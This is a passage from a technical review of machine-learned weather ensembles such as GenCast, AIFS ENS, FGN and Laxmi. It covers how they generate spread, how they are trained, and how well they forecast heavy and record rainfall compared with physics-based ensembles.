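This method often gives too little spread. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) reports that the spread of one such ensemble shrank over the first 36 hours and stayed much smaller than the error of the ensemble average. Doubling the initial differences helped only modestly. Price and colleagues had to add random changes to GraphCast's starting states, and the ensemble was still consistently overconfident.

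The pattern of the changes to a model's starting state matters as well as their size. A method called breeding runs the model from two slightly different states, scales the difference back down after a few hours, and repeats this until mostly fast-growing differences remain. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Global Weather Forecasting Models Capture Extreme Events?*, tested 50-member ensembles from three learned models for August 2022, when floods devastated Pakistan. Random noise gave too little spread. Bred differences scaled to the model's usual errors worked best, but all the learned ensembles still did worse than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on Pakistan's extreme rain.

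Learned models may be prone to this because they lack the "butterfly effect", in which tiny errors grow very fast at small scales and then spread to larger ones. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this lack more to the training data than to the squared error. ERA5 leaves out the smallest and fastest motions, so a network trained on it can represent their average effect on large weather systems without reproducing the rapid error growth they cause.

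One test of the idea used a simplified mathematical atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but tiny errors grew slowly. A network trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the fast growth, although it was also trained with squared error, and its forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, showed the same trade-off. With one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, small errors grew much faster, and the useful range of its forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This result is harder to interpret because the one-hour version also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

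If this explanation is right, the accuracy and the missing spread have the same cause, and developers have to add spread in some way other than slightly changing the starting state.

### Sampling from noise with GenCast

GenCast uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. It makes each 12-hour step as follows:

1. The computer fills a global grid with random numbers.
2. The network takes these numbers and the two latest weather states, and outputs a less noisy estimate of how the weather will change.
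3. The network refines this estimate several more times.
4. The computer adds the finished change to the current state and starts the next step with new random numbers.

A 15-day forecast takes 30 steps, and using different random numbers produces a different ensemble member. Developers train the network by adding noise to real weather changes from the ERA5 reanalysis and having it recover the originals.

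The denoising objective is also a squared error, but it doesn't produce smoothed members. For the storm that could hit cell A or cell B, the network's best estimate in the first pass is some rain in both cells, because the grid is nearly all noise. The remaining noise happens to favour one cell, perhaps A. The next pass then starts from a grid that is already wetter in A, which makes a storm in A the better estimate, and by the last pass all the rain is there. Different random numbers can put the storm in B instead.

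The members represent the range of weather that could follow from the two starting states, including the effects of motions that the grid can't resolve. Price and colleagues also altered the starting states to represent errors in them. But all members use the same network weights, so the ensemble leaves out uncertainty about the network itself. If training made GenCast too dry over a mountain range, every member would be too dry there.

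### Training members together on the CRPS

AIFS ENS, ECMWF's learned ensemble, and FGN, which Google also released as WeatherNext 2, need only one pass through the network per step. Their developers feed random numbers into the network during training, produce a few members from the same starting state, and score them together with the CRPS. For two members x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, the fair version is

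loss = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Some learned weather models are trained to produce ensembles using a loss with a term that lowers it when the members differ. This keeps the members from collapsing into one forecast. For example, if a town has an equal chance of 0 mm and 100 mm of rain, the term favors an ensemble with members near both amounts over one in which every member predicts 50 mm.

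| Forecast by each member | Average distance from the outcome | Half the average distance between members | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 mm | 50 mm | 0 mm | 50 mm |
| 0 or 100 mm at random, with equal chances | 50 mm | 25 mm | 25 mm |
| 0 or 200 mm at random, with equal chances | 100 mm | 50 mm | 50 mm |

Without the last term, the first two forecasts would have the same loss, and training would not make the members differ. With it, the honest forecast has the lowest loss. Making the members too different also raises the loss, because they end up further from the outcome.

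If x₁ is exactly right, the fair score is zero whatever x₂ is, even 1,000 mm. Lang and colleagues fixed this by mixing 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one. If 100 mm falls and x₁ is exactly right, an x₂ of 1,000 mm then gives a loss of about 11 mm.

Since the CRPS is so insensitive to the far tail, training on it does little to correct the chance of extreme rain.

AIFS ENS draws separate random noise for each point of the network's internal grid, whereas FGN uses a single set of 32 random numbers for the whole globe at each step. According to Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, this helps FGN produce weather that is consistent from place to place, even though the training loss scores each place separately. Consistency matters for floods because a river's level depends on whether many places upstream are wet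 at the same time. Some FGN maps show a faint honeycomb pattern, which may mean that 32 numbers are slightly too few.

In AIFS ENS, the injected noise represents uncertainty about how the weather will develop, and altered starting states represent uncertainty about the present. Lang and colleagues started all training members from the same ERA5 state, so the network may have learned to use its noise to cover errors in that state too. Live forecasts also alter the starting states, so they may count some of that uncertainty twice. This may be why the ensemble's spread for the broad pressure pattern outside the tropics was larger than its error, the opposite of overconfidence. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* still describes the ensemble as slightly too spread out. The ensemble also leaves out uncertainty about the network, because all its members share one set of weights.

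It is less clear whether the members of these ensembles diverge at small scales as they should. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared how much winds about 5.5 km above the ground differed between members in GenCast, AIFS ENS, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, the NeuralGCM ensemble and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It concluded that the learned models struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. The evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM, whose spread at wavelengths of about 400 km began at less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's and never caught up. The other three started with about as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread had already levelled off at that scale, so the test couldn't show how they handle tiny errors. The test also covered only one starting date.

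### Using several networks

Developers can represent uncertainty about the network itself by training several networks from different random starting weights. The networks end up with different weights because the data are limited and training is partly random. FGN uses four networks, and in Alet and colleagues' tests each supplied 14 of the 56 ensemble members. One network produced unstable forecasts during development, and the team had to replace it.

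Saving one network at several points during its training takes less computation than training several networks separately. The Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes in San Diego combined 90 saved versions with six bred starting states. Its paper *Toward Calibrated Ensembles of Neural Weather Model Forecasts* (2025) reports that a single graphics processor produced the resulting 540 five-day forecasts in five minutes.

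Networks with the same design and training data tend to share errors, which limits what either approach can add. Suppose each network's average forecast has a typical error of 40 mm and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging four networks cuts the typical error to 37 mm and averaging 29 cuts it to 36 mm, but no number of networks can bring it below 35.8 mm.

### How rainfall enters

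The AIFS network outputs rainfall but doesn't use it as input for the next step. It estimates rain from the pattern of winds, temperature and humidity, based on how rainfall in ERA5 has related to such patterns. This doesn't guarantee that the rain matches the moisture the air loses. AIFS ENS also gives rainfall totals only for six-hour periods, so it can't distinguish 60 mm that falls steadily from 60 mm that falls in one hour.

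The output can contain basic errors. The first AIFS ENS produced tiny amounts of rain far too often. Clare, Hahner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that ECMWF reduced the problem in the second version by forcing the network's rainfall to be zero or more.

The network learns rainfall from its training dataset, including that dataset's errors. ERA5 has too little heavy rain, and GenCast's and FGN's main results leave out rainfall because their developers didn't trust the data used to check it. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* describes Laxmi, a Google model that keeps the AIFS ensemble's design and loss but learns rainfall from IMERG's satellite estimates instead of ERA5. Its developers also removed ERA5's thunderstorm rain, snowfall and runoff from the training data, because these could contradict the satellite amounts. Laxmi therefore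 avoids ERA5's rainfall errors but learns IMERG's. Its training data also start later, in June 2000, so it has fewer past storms to learn from.

### Thousands of members

A learned forecast takes so little computing that ensembles can be far larger than physics-based ones. *Huge ensembles* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7,424-member ensemble from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that combines 29 separately trained networks with 256 bred starting states for each. The team ran 15-day forecasts from every day of summer 2023. Each day's ensemble took 256 GPUs 45 minutes, or about a minute and a half of GPU time per member. Storage was harder to manage, since 12 variables for the whole summer filled about two petabytes.

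The team chose the ensemble's size so that, for a bell curve, about one member would lie four standard deviations from the average. Reaching five standard deviations would take about a million members. In one ten-day forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, a 58-member ensemble gave a 17% chance of extreme heat, and the full ensemble gave 18%. The full ensemble narrowed the 95% interval for sampling error from 9–28% to 17–19%.

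A huge ensemble could also lower the upper limit on the probability of a rainfall total that no member reaches. If a single forecast predicts 150 mm and none of 50 independent members reaches it, the model's own probability of that much rain could still be as high as 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. If none of 7,424 does, the upper limit is 0.04%. This is useful only if the model can produce such rain, and the Berkeley team tested heat, not rain.

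Increasing the ensemble from 58 to 7,424 members improved the CRPS for all cases by less than about 5%. A score calculated only for hot extremes that occurred improved by about 20%, but that gain alone is not enough to rank forecasts because the score includes only days selected by their outcome.

Adding members doesn't repair a bias that all the members share. Ten days ahead, ECMWF's 50-member ensemble had no member hot enough in 3.5% of warmer-than-average cases. That rate isn't a sign of poor calibration, because a perfect ensemble of that size would miss on the high side in one of every 51 cases overall, or up to about 4% of the warm ones. The 7,424-member Berkeley ensemble missed at least 0.32% of warm cases, more than ten times the roughly 0.03% expected from a perfect ensemble of its size. Mahesh and colleagues suggest that its average may have been biased in those cases.

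Physics-based and learned ensembles can also make the same error. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. ECMWF found that members of both its ensembles placed the rain well but underestimated the heaviest amounts. Some of the shortfall is inevitable, because the forecasts are averages over grid cells. The rest is a bias that enlarging or combining the ensembles would not remove.

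### What weather services run in late 2026

ECMWF replaced the first version of AIFS ENS with a second on 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the new version still has 51 members and a grid of about 31 km, and it runs four times a day, out to 15 days. ECMWF trained it on ERA5 data for 1979–2022 and then on its own more recent analyses. A new loss that scores the members at several spatial scales replaced the blurring step in the roll-out. The control member starts from the unaltered analysis but also receives injected noise, so it isn't equivalent to the physics-based control.

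ECMWF also runs a learned single forecast, AIFS Single. The centre stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other outside models on the same day. In the United States, NOAA runs a learned single forecast and a learned ensemble. In HGEFS, it pools the learned ensemble with its physics-based one.

These systems still depend on physics-based models for their training data and starting states. When ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS with analyses from the upgraded physics-based model, errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. ECMWF therefore retrained AIFS on trial data from the upgraded model and introduced the new versions of both systems together.

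## Evidence on learned global models up to 15 days ahead

ECMWF and NOAA run learned ensembles every day, but few researchers have tested how well such ensembles forecast heavy rain. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 peer-reviewed studies that compared learned or hybrid forecasts of extremes with physics-based ones. Fewer studies covered rain than temperature or wind. Most of the rain studies tested single forecasts over one region, and their results for extreme rain were mixed. Some newer studies test rainfall ensembles, but in two of the main ones the developers tested their own models.

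### Laxmi and ECMWF's two ensembles

Laxmi, the Google version of the AIFS ensemble that learns rainfall from IMERG's satellite estimates, has the most detailed scores for heavy rain. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* reports results for 94 Laxmi forecasts with 50 members each, run between February and December 2024, after the training data ends. It scores 24-hour totals from Laxmi, the AIFS ensemble and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble against IMERG on a 25 km grid between 60°S and 60°N. The table gives the results one day ahead.

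| Measure | Laxmi compared with the AIFS ensemble | Laxmi compared with the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 19.3% lower | 20.1% lower |
| Typical error of the ensemble average | 8.7% lower | 8.9% lower |
| Brier skill score at the 95th percentile | 57.2% higher | 54.4% higher |

A place exceeds its 95th percentile of daily rain on about 18 days a year, so that threshold is well below most flooding rain. The 57% gain in skill score is also smaller than it sounds. If the AIFS ensemble's skill score were 0.20, Laxmi's would be 0.31, and its Brier score would be about 14% lower. Laxmi stayed ahead of the AIFS ensemble at every lead time out to 15 days, but by day ten its CRPS was only 3.4% better.

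The two columns are similar because ECMWF's two ensembles scored almost the same. Judging by the percentages, the AIFS ensemble's CRPS one day ahead was about 1% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and its skill at the 95th percentile was about 2% lower. Its largest CRPS gain over the physics-based ensemble was 6.4%.

The AIFS ensemble was more overconfident, however. One day ahead, the spread-skill ratio, which is 1 when the spread matches the error, was 0.83 for Laxmi, 0.50 for the AIFS ensemble and 0.66 for the physics-based ensemble. If rainfall errors followed a bell curve, 90% ranges from the three ensembles would contain the outcome about 83%, 59% and 72% of the time, respectively. Laxmi's ratio rose above 0.97 by day 15, while the ratio never passed 0.77 for the AIFS ensemble or 0.83 for the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF describes the AIFS ensemble as slightly too spread out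 in general, so the same ensemble can have too much spread for the pressure pattern and far too little for rain.

The developers also counted how often each model produced heavy rain, pooling all lead times. Daily totals above 50 mm were 68% as frequent in Laxmi's forecasts as in IMERG, and about 30% as frequent in each of the two ECMWF ensembles. For totals above 100 mm, the figure was 38% for Laxmi, 17% for the physics-based ensemble and 4% for AIFS Single, which ECMWF trained on squared error. Laxmi produced no totals above 300 mm, while the physics-based ensemble produced them at about 10% of the observed frequency.

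Getting these frequencies right is necessary for calibration, because an ensemble's average probability of an event equals the share of its member forecasts that contain the event. A model could still get them right while putting every storm on the wrong day. If IMERG is correct, the physics-based ensemble's average probability of more than 100 mm is about a sixth of what it should be, and Laxmi's is about two-fifths. Laxmi therefore gives too little probability to the heaviest rain, even though its spread is much closer to its typical error.

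### Ten Indian storms

The developers then tested the three ensembles on all ten tropical systems of at least depression strength that made landfall in India between March 2024 and September 2025. Each forecast started at least 72 hours before landfall. They scored the forecasts of total rain within 500 km of the storm's observed track over four days, from one day before landfall to three days after. They then counted the storms for which each ensemble had the lowest Brier score.

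| Rain over the four days | Laxmi best | AIFS ensemble best | Physics-based ensemble best |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 or 100 mm (two contests per storm) | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| More than 150 mm | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| More than 250 mm | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the three ensembles were equally good, Laxmi would win seven or more of ten storms only about 2% of the time, so its lead at 150 mm is probably real. The tie at 250 mm is harder to interpret, because a model that is better in 70% of storms would still win five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. Laxmi also had the lowest average Brier score at every threshold, including 250 mm.

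The developers chose the storms by strength and landfall, not rainfall, so the test largely avoids rewarding ensembles that always predict disaster. But it ignores false alarms more than 500 km from the observed track.

A grid cell counted as warned when at least 15 of the 50 members passed the threshold. Laxmi detected the most heavy rain without many false alarms, whereas the physics-based ensemble had many false alarms at the high thresholds. Worldwide, the same ensemble produces far too few days above 100 mm, so a model can underpredict heavy rain overall but overpredict it in one kind of storm.

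Laxmi also had the best Brier score at 100 mm for four of the five hurricanes that struck the United States in the period.

### What scoring against IMERG does to the comparison

Laxmi was trained to reproduce IMERG and scored against it, so matching IMERG's errors improves its scores. Testing on a year outside the training data doesn't remove this advantage, because IMERG's errors persist from year to year.

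The spread-skill ratios have the same problem. Suppose the AIFS ensemble has a spread of 5 mm and a typical error of 10 mm against IMERG, a ratio of 0.50. If 6 mm of that error comes from independent differences between IMERG and ERA5, the source of the ensemble's rainfall training data, the typical error against ERA5 is √(10² − 6²) = 8 mm and the ratio is 0.63. The ensemble should allow for ERA5's errors because actual rainfall differs from ERA5, but it can't reasonably allow for errors that exist only in IMERG.

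Training on IMERG also partly corrects the forecasts, because the model learns to predict the rainfall amounts that IMERG would record for a given state of the atmosphere. The developers compared Laxmi with uncorrected forecasts, but weather services often correct raw forecasts before using them. Mapping the AIFS ensemble's rainfall amounts onto IMERG's might achieve part of Laxmi's gain.

A coarser version of Laxmi, with a grid of about 100 km, and a rainfall version of NeuralGCM, with a grid of about 280 km, were also trained on IMERG's rainfall. Laxmi had lower errors than either when the developers compared them on the coarser grids, but all three had similar spread-skill ratios. The better calibration therefore seems to come more from the rainfall data than from the finer grid. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from learning real rain and how much from learning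 IMERG's peculiarities.

Laxmi isn't ready for daily use either. It was trained on ERA5 atmospheric data, and its developers note that live forecasts would require further training on real-time analyses. Its scores also compare it with the published design of the AIFS ensemble, so they may not apply to the version ECMWF introduced in May 2026.

### CSU-PCAST and NOAA's ensemble

*CSU-PCAST* reports a similar test against GEFS, the physics-based half of NOAA's HGEFS. Tianyi Xiong and Haonan Chen of Colorado State University trained a network on ERA5 atmospheric data and IMERG rainfall data for 1998–2018, then fed it random noise to produce 30 ensemble members. The forecasts started from NOAA's live analyses, which makes this test closer to daily forecasting than Laxmi's. Xiong and Chen scored six-hour rainfall against IMERG for January and July 2023, out to 15 days.

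CSU-PCAST had a better CRPS than GEFS at all lead times. Its Brier scores were also better at all lead times for the 0.1, 1 and 5 mm thresholds. For 10 and 20 mm, they were clearly better until about days eight to ten, then slightly worse.

Xiong and Chen also scored each ensemble's average with the critical success index (hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms). CSU-PCAST's average kept some skill at 10 and 20 mm between days 10 and 15, after GEFS had lost nearly all of its skill. This apparent advantage may be a symptom of overconfidence. By day 10, storms are in different places across the members of a well-spread ensemble, so the average should rarely reach 20 mm. An average that still does may come from members that are too alike, which would also explain the worse Brier scores. The spread-skill ratio at those lead times would show whether they are.

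The comparison put GEFS at a disadvantage because Xiong and Chen interpolated its rain from a grid of about 50 km to 25 km, which can't restore the peaks lost on the coarser grid, and because only CSU-PCAST had learned from the reference data. Two months also contain few independent heavy storms, and 20 mm in six hours is too little to flood most places. Xiong and Chen say their model is also better than ECMWF's ensemble, but their main results compare it only with GEFS.

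### Correcting every model first in Africa

Correcting each model to the same rainfall data before scoring it removes some of these problems. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, did this over Africa for GraphCast, GenCast, FGN and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They converted each forecast into a probability distribution with the method that Biegert's team used for records. To rely less on hindsight, they held out two years at a time between 2020 and 2025 and fitted the distributions to the remaining years.

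They repeated the test with three products that blend satellite and gauge data: IMERG, NOAA's RFEv2, and CHIRPS from the University of California, Santa Barbara. In areas and months that average at least 1 mm of rain a day, the learned models beat the physics-based ensemble on all three. Their CRPS was lower by about 0.007 mm an hour with IMERG and by about half that with the other two, so the size of their advantage depends on the satellite product, even after correction.

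The median gain for FGN and GraphCast was about 5% in most seasons and lead times. This counts only grid cells where the difference was statistically significant, so the typical gain over the whole continent is probably smaller. When IMERG was the reference, the gains were largest in eastern and southern Africa from October to May, at 7–10%. Around Cameroon and Gabon, they exceeded 15% one day ahead from June to September and were 2–5% at longer lead times.

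Above 2,000 m, the learned models had little or no advantage. With RFEv2 as the reference, the physics-based ensemble was slightly better there at lead times under seven days. Its finer grid more accurately represents the mountains that force moist air to rise and drop its rain. This result is uncertain because high ground makes up a small part of the sample, but GraphCast's poor scores in the mountains of Ecuador are consistent with it.

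Measured against CHIRPS, every model did worse than climatology in dry areas. Nath and colleagues suspect a fault in the data, because CHIRPS automatically records zero wherever the long-run average is zero. Models often forecast a trace of rain in such places, and each trace counts as an error. A test that used only CHIRPS and included deserts would have made all the models look nearly useless.

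The African test is a limited check on overconfidence because it scored all rainfall amounts rather than extremes. For the ensembles, Nath and colleagues also applied the correction to the average of the members, which discards the spread. Their results suggest that FGN's average contains more information about rain than the physics-based ensemble's, but they don't show whether FGN's own probabilities are calibrated. On this measure, FGN did about as well as GraphCast's single forecast at shorter lead times and better at longer ones.

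### Atmospheric rivers

Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the heavy rain to places such as California, western Europe and New Zealand. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,564 of them from April 2021 to December 2024. Using IMERG as the reference, it compares 24-hour rainfall forecasts made one to ten days ahead by GraphCast and AIFS Single with those from GFS, NOAA's physics-based single forecast, and with the GEFS average.

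The learned models appeared far more accurate than the physics-based ones. One day ahead, the correlation between forecast and observed rain was above 0.70 for both learned models, compared with less than about 0.13 for GFS and the GEFS average. By day ten, the learned models' correlations had fallen to between 0.27 and 0.29, still well above those of the physics-based models. Vicens-Miquel and colleagues also calculated a fractions skill score, which compares the share of nearby cells above a threshold in the forecast with the share in the observations, with 1 being a perfect score. For rain above the local 95th percentile one day ahead, the score was about 0.61 for the learned models and 0.22–0.24 for GFS and the GEFS average.

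These physics-based scores are too low to accept without further checks. The neighbourhoods were 15 grid cells wide, or about 400 km, which should be wide enough to allow for most errors in a storm's position one day ahead. On day one, GFS also produced each rainfall amount about as often as it was observed, so the scores imply that it put realistic rain in the wrong places almost everywhere. Other tests contradict this. For example, Stovern and colleagues found that GEFS had considerable skill for six-hour rain over the eastern United States one day ahead in the cool season. An error in matching the times or grids of the NOAA forecasts to the observations could produce such low scores. Until other researchers reproduce the scores, they are weak evidence of a large gap between learned and physics-based forecasts.

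The results for the learned models alone are more believable. One day ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast too much rain where the observed total exceeded the 95th percentile. The excess disappeared around days seven and eight, and by day ten they forecast too little. Models trained on squared error should show this pattern. The comparison with GEFS is also of little use for judging ensemble probabilities, because it used only the ensemble average, which smooths heavy rain much as training on squared error does.

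### Tests against rain gauges

Rain gauges are the best check on models that learned from satellite data. *Assessment of high-resolution physical and AI-based precipitation forecasts in the Ecuadorian Tropics* (Iza-Wong, Moldovan and colleagues, 2026) compared several single forecasts, made one to ten days ahead, with 2023 and 2024 readings from 30 stations on Ecuador's coast and in the Andes. Among the established models, AIFS had the highest overall skill and GraphCast the lowest. An experimental AIFS trained on IMERG satellite data had higher overall skill than any of them. For extreme rain, physics-based models were more reliable, and the most effective was a 4 km model from the European Union's Destination Earth programme.

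This gives Laxmi some independent support, because a model that learned IMERG's rainfall also did better at gauges. The support is only partly independent, since NASA adjusts the final version of IMERG to monthly gauge totals. The finding about extremes is based on a small sample. A station exceeds its 99th percentile about seven times in two years, so 30 stations would supply about 220 cases, many of them from the same storms. The results also come from a conference abstract that gives rankings but no scores.

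Esperson and Trotta tested RainForests against rain gauges in Australia, and AIFS also did better than the physics-based model for heavy totals. The results may differ from those in Ecuador because of the flatter terrain, the correction or the physics-based model's coarser grid.

Other regional studies in the review by Messori and colleagues show that rankings for heavy rain depend on the score. Over China, AIFS had smaller errors than ECMWF's physics-based model one to five days ahead, but which model was better for extremes depended on the score. Over Bangladesh, GraphCast had the smallest errors in one- to three-day rainfall forecasts, but for extreme events it had a lower critical success index and more false alarms than the physics-based forecasts from ECMWF and NOAA. In California, learned models that do well against ERA5 had no advantage over physics-based models when compared with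 weather station observations.

FGN and the AIFS ensemble have been tested less directly. The African scores for FGN and the Laxmi team's scores for the AIFS ensemble both use satellite products. Neither shows how often rain at a gauge exceeds 100 mm when the ensemble gives a 30% chance of it.

### Rain heavier than any in the training data

A learned model might also fail when rain is heavier than any in its training data. The dispute over record-breaking weather did not settle this question for rain, but one storm provides a detailed test. On 16 April 2024, extreme rain flooded the United Arab Emirates. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, give a highest 24-hour total of 259.5 mm, reportedly a national record. Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth of rain.

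Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, tested three learned models on this storm. They used ERA5's average rainfall over a 100 by 100 km box around Dubai, which reached 60 mm in 12 hours. ERA5's highest value for the box between 1979 and 2021, a period that includes the models' training years, was 33 mm.

| Forecast | Lead time | Highest 12-hour rainfall in the Dubai box |
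|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 8 days | More than 40 mm |
| GraphCast | 5 days | More than 50 mm |
| AIFS | 5 days | More than 50 mm |
| FuXi | 5 days | About 25 mm |
| FuXi | 1 day | 44 mm |

GraphCast and AIFS therefore forecast far more rain around Dubai than their training data contained for that area. Sun and colleagues considered two explanations. One is extrapolation, in which the model learns from weaker storms near Dubai and extends the pattern to a stronger one. The other is translocation, in which the model learns from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere and applies what it learned to Dubai. The storm was an extratropical cyclone, a low-pressure system with warm and cold fronts. The training data contained many such cyclones between 20°N and 50°N with more rain than the Dubai storm, the heaviest of which produced 126 mm in 12 hours.

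To test translocation, meaning whether GraphCast had learned from similar storms elsewhere, the team capped those storms' rainfall in the training data at 30 mm per 12 hours and left the data for the Dubai area unchanged. They then continued training GraphCast on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm, although it should have stayed about the same if the model had been extrapolating from local storms. The retrained model still predicted the storm's circulation correctly, and its global scores over 72 other forecasts in 2024 barely changed.

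The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast applies rainfall amounts learned in one region to forecasts for another. A likely reason is that the network uses the same weights everywhere, so training on a storm over Florida also changes the forecast for Dubai. But the altered data falsely showed that such storms never bring more than 30 mm. Training on false amounts is a different test from leaving strong storms out of the data and seeing whether the model can forecast them.

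An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did withhold them. When they trained the learned model FourCastNet without any category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, it could not forecast category 5 cyclones. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, it could still forecast category 5 cyclones there. Both experiments suggest that a learned model can forecast events more extreme than the local record, provided that its training data include similar and equally strong storms from elsewhere.

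GraphCast did much worse on storms near the global maximum. Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest extratropical cyclones in the 20°N–50°N band from 2020 to 2023, with peaks of about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included heavier cases. The team concluded that GraphCast can't extrapolate and performs poorly even on rare amounts that are in its training data.

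The five-storm test exaggerates this weakness, because the team chose the storms for being the wettest. GraphCast was also trained to minimize squared error, so a low total may reflect uncertainty about where the rain would fall rather than an inability to produce it. FuXi's Dubai forecasts support this explanation, since they rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead. A learned ensemble would be a better test, because if it can represent such storms, some of its members should reach 90 to 100 mm even when the average doesn't.

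According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast similarly forecast too little total rain for the July 2021 event in the Chinese province of Henan, which broke the national hourly rainfall record. Its totals were too low even when the run started as the rain began, and ECMWF's physics-based single forecast gave better totals. GraphCast predicted the location of the rain better than the physics-based forecast did and, a few days ahead, also predicted its timing better.

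The Dubai result doesn't show that learned models beat physics-based ones in unprecedented rain, because Sun and colleagues didn't test a physics-based model. They note that ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast this storm quite accurately. And 50 mm over a 100 km box is not the amount that flooded the airport, so a forecaster would still have had to turn it into likely totals at individual places.

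### Where learned ensembles match or beat physics-based ones

The table gathers the main tests. Only the Laxmi and CSU-PCAST studies scored the probabilities that a learned ensemble produces for heavy rain.

| Test | Compared with | Reference | Rain scored | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laxmi, worldwide, 2024 | AIFS ensemble and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | IMERG | 24-hour totals, including above the 95th percentile | 1–15 days | Laxmi better throughout, but it produced no totals above 300 mm |
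| Laxmi, ten Indian storms, 2024–2025 | The same two ensembles | IMERG | Four-day totals above 50 to 250 mm | At least 3 days before landfall | Laxmi best most often up to 150 mm, level with the physics-based ensemble at 250 mm |
| CSU-PCAST, worldwide, two months of 2023 | GEFS | IMERG | 0.1 to 20 mm in six hours | Up to 15 days | CSU-PCAST better, except at 10 and 20 mm after days 8–10 |
| GraphCast, GenCast and FGN, Africa, 2020–2025 | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, all corrected | Three satellite–gauge products | All amounts | 1–9 days | Learned models about 5% better, with little or no gain above 2,000 m |
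| GraphCast and AIFS Single, atmospheric rivers, 2021–2024 | GFS and the GEFS average | IMERG | 24-hour totals, including above the 95th percentile | 1–10 days | Learned models far better, but the physics-based scores look faulty |
| AIFS and GraphCast, Ecuador, 2023–2024 | Physics-based models, including one on a 4 km grid | 30 gauges | All amounts, including up to the 99th percentile | 1–10 days | AIFS better overall, physics-based models better for extremes |
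| GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi, Dubai, April 2024 | None | ERA5 | 12-hour average over a 100 km box | 1–8 days | GraphCast and AIFS passed the local training maximum |

For ordinary and moderately heavy rain over large areas, learned ensembles now match or beat physics-based ones. The AIFS ensemble equals or slightly beats ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on CRPS, and models that learn from satellite rainfall beat it by more. Part of that larger improvement comes from the choice of reference, but the results from Africa and Ecuador suggest that some of it is real.

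The learned models' advantage shrinks at the rainfall totals that cause the worst floods. Physics-based ensembles still produce some rain above 300 mm a day where Laxmi produces none, and they performed equally well at 250 mm in the Indian storms. Physics-based models on fine grids also perform better over mountains. The AIFS ensemble also needs careful use because it is overconfident about rain, which its good CRPS doesn't reveal.

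Messori and colleagues found a similar division across their 73 studies. Learned models tend to predict the large-scale pattern and a storm's position better, while physics-based models tend to predict its peak intensity better. Some hybrid systems combine these strengths. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm totals up to 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied its boundary conditions. With GFS boundary conditions, the limit was three days. This result comes from a single flood chosen after it happened, so it doesn't show how often the method would raise false alarms.

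The AIFS ensemble produces daily totals above 50 mm only about 30% as often as they occur in IMERG. If a forecaster uses it to check a single forecast of 180 mm, a lack of members near that total is therefore weak evidence against the forecast. The physics-based ensemble produces more of the heaviest totals, so it is worth checking its members separately before dismissing the forecast.

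## Evidence on learned models for the next 24 hours

On 4 July 2025, about 170 mm of rain fell in three hours at Hunt, in the Texas Hill Country, according to NASA's *Tracking Weather Extremes*. The University of Maryland's *Catastrophic Flooding Strikes Texas* (2025) reports that the Guadalupe River there rose more than 20 feet (6 m) in under 90 minutes. Most global learned models give rainfall totals for six hours or more, so all of that rain could fall within one time step. Their grid cells are also too large, because a cell 28 km across covers nearly 800 km², and rain that falls a few kilometres away, across a ridge, can drain into a different river. Flood managers need hourly amounts on a grid of a few kilometres, from a recent forecast.

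In the United States, the standard physics-based models for the next 24 hours have a grid of about 3 km. The HRRR produces a new single forecast every hour. HREF, a ten-member ensemble, ran every six hours until REFS replaced it in November 2026. The National Weather Service also issues the National Blend of Models (NBM), which statistically combines forecasts from many models.

### The early radar-trained systems

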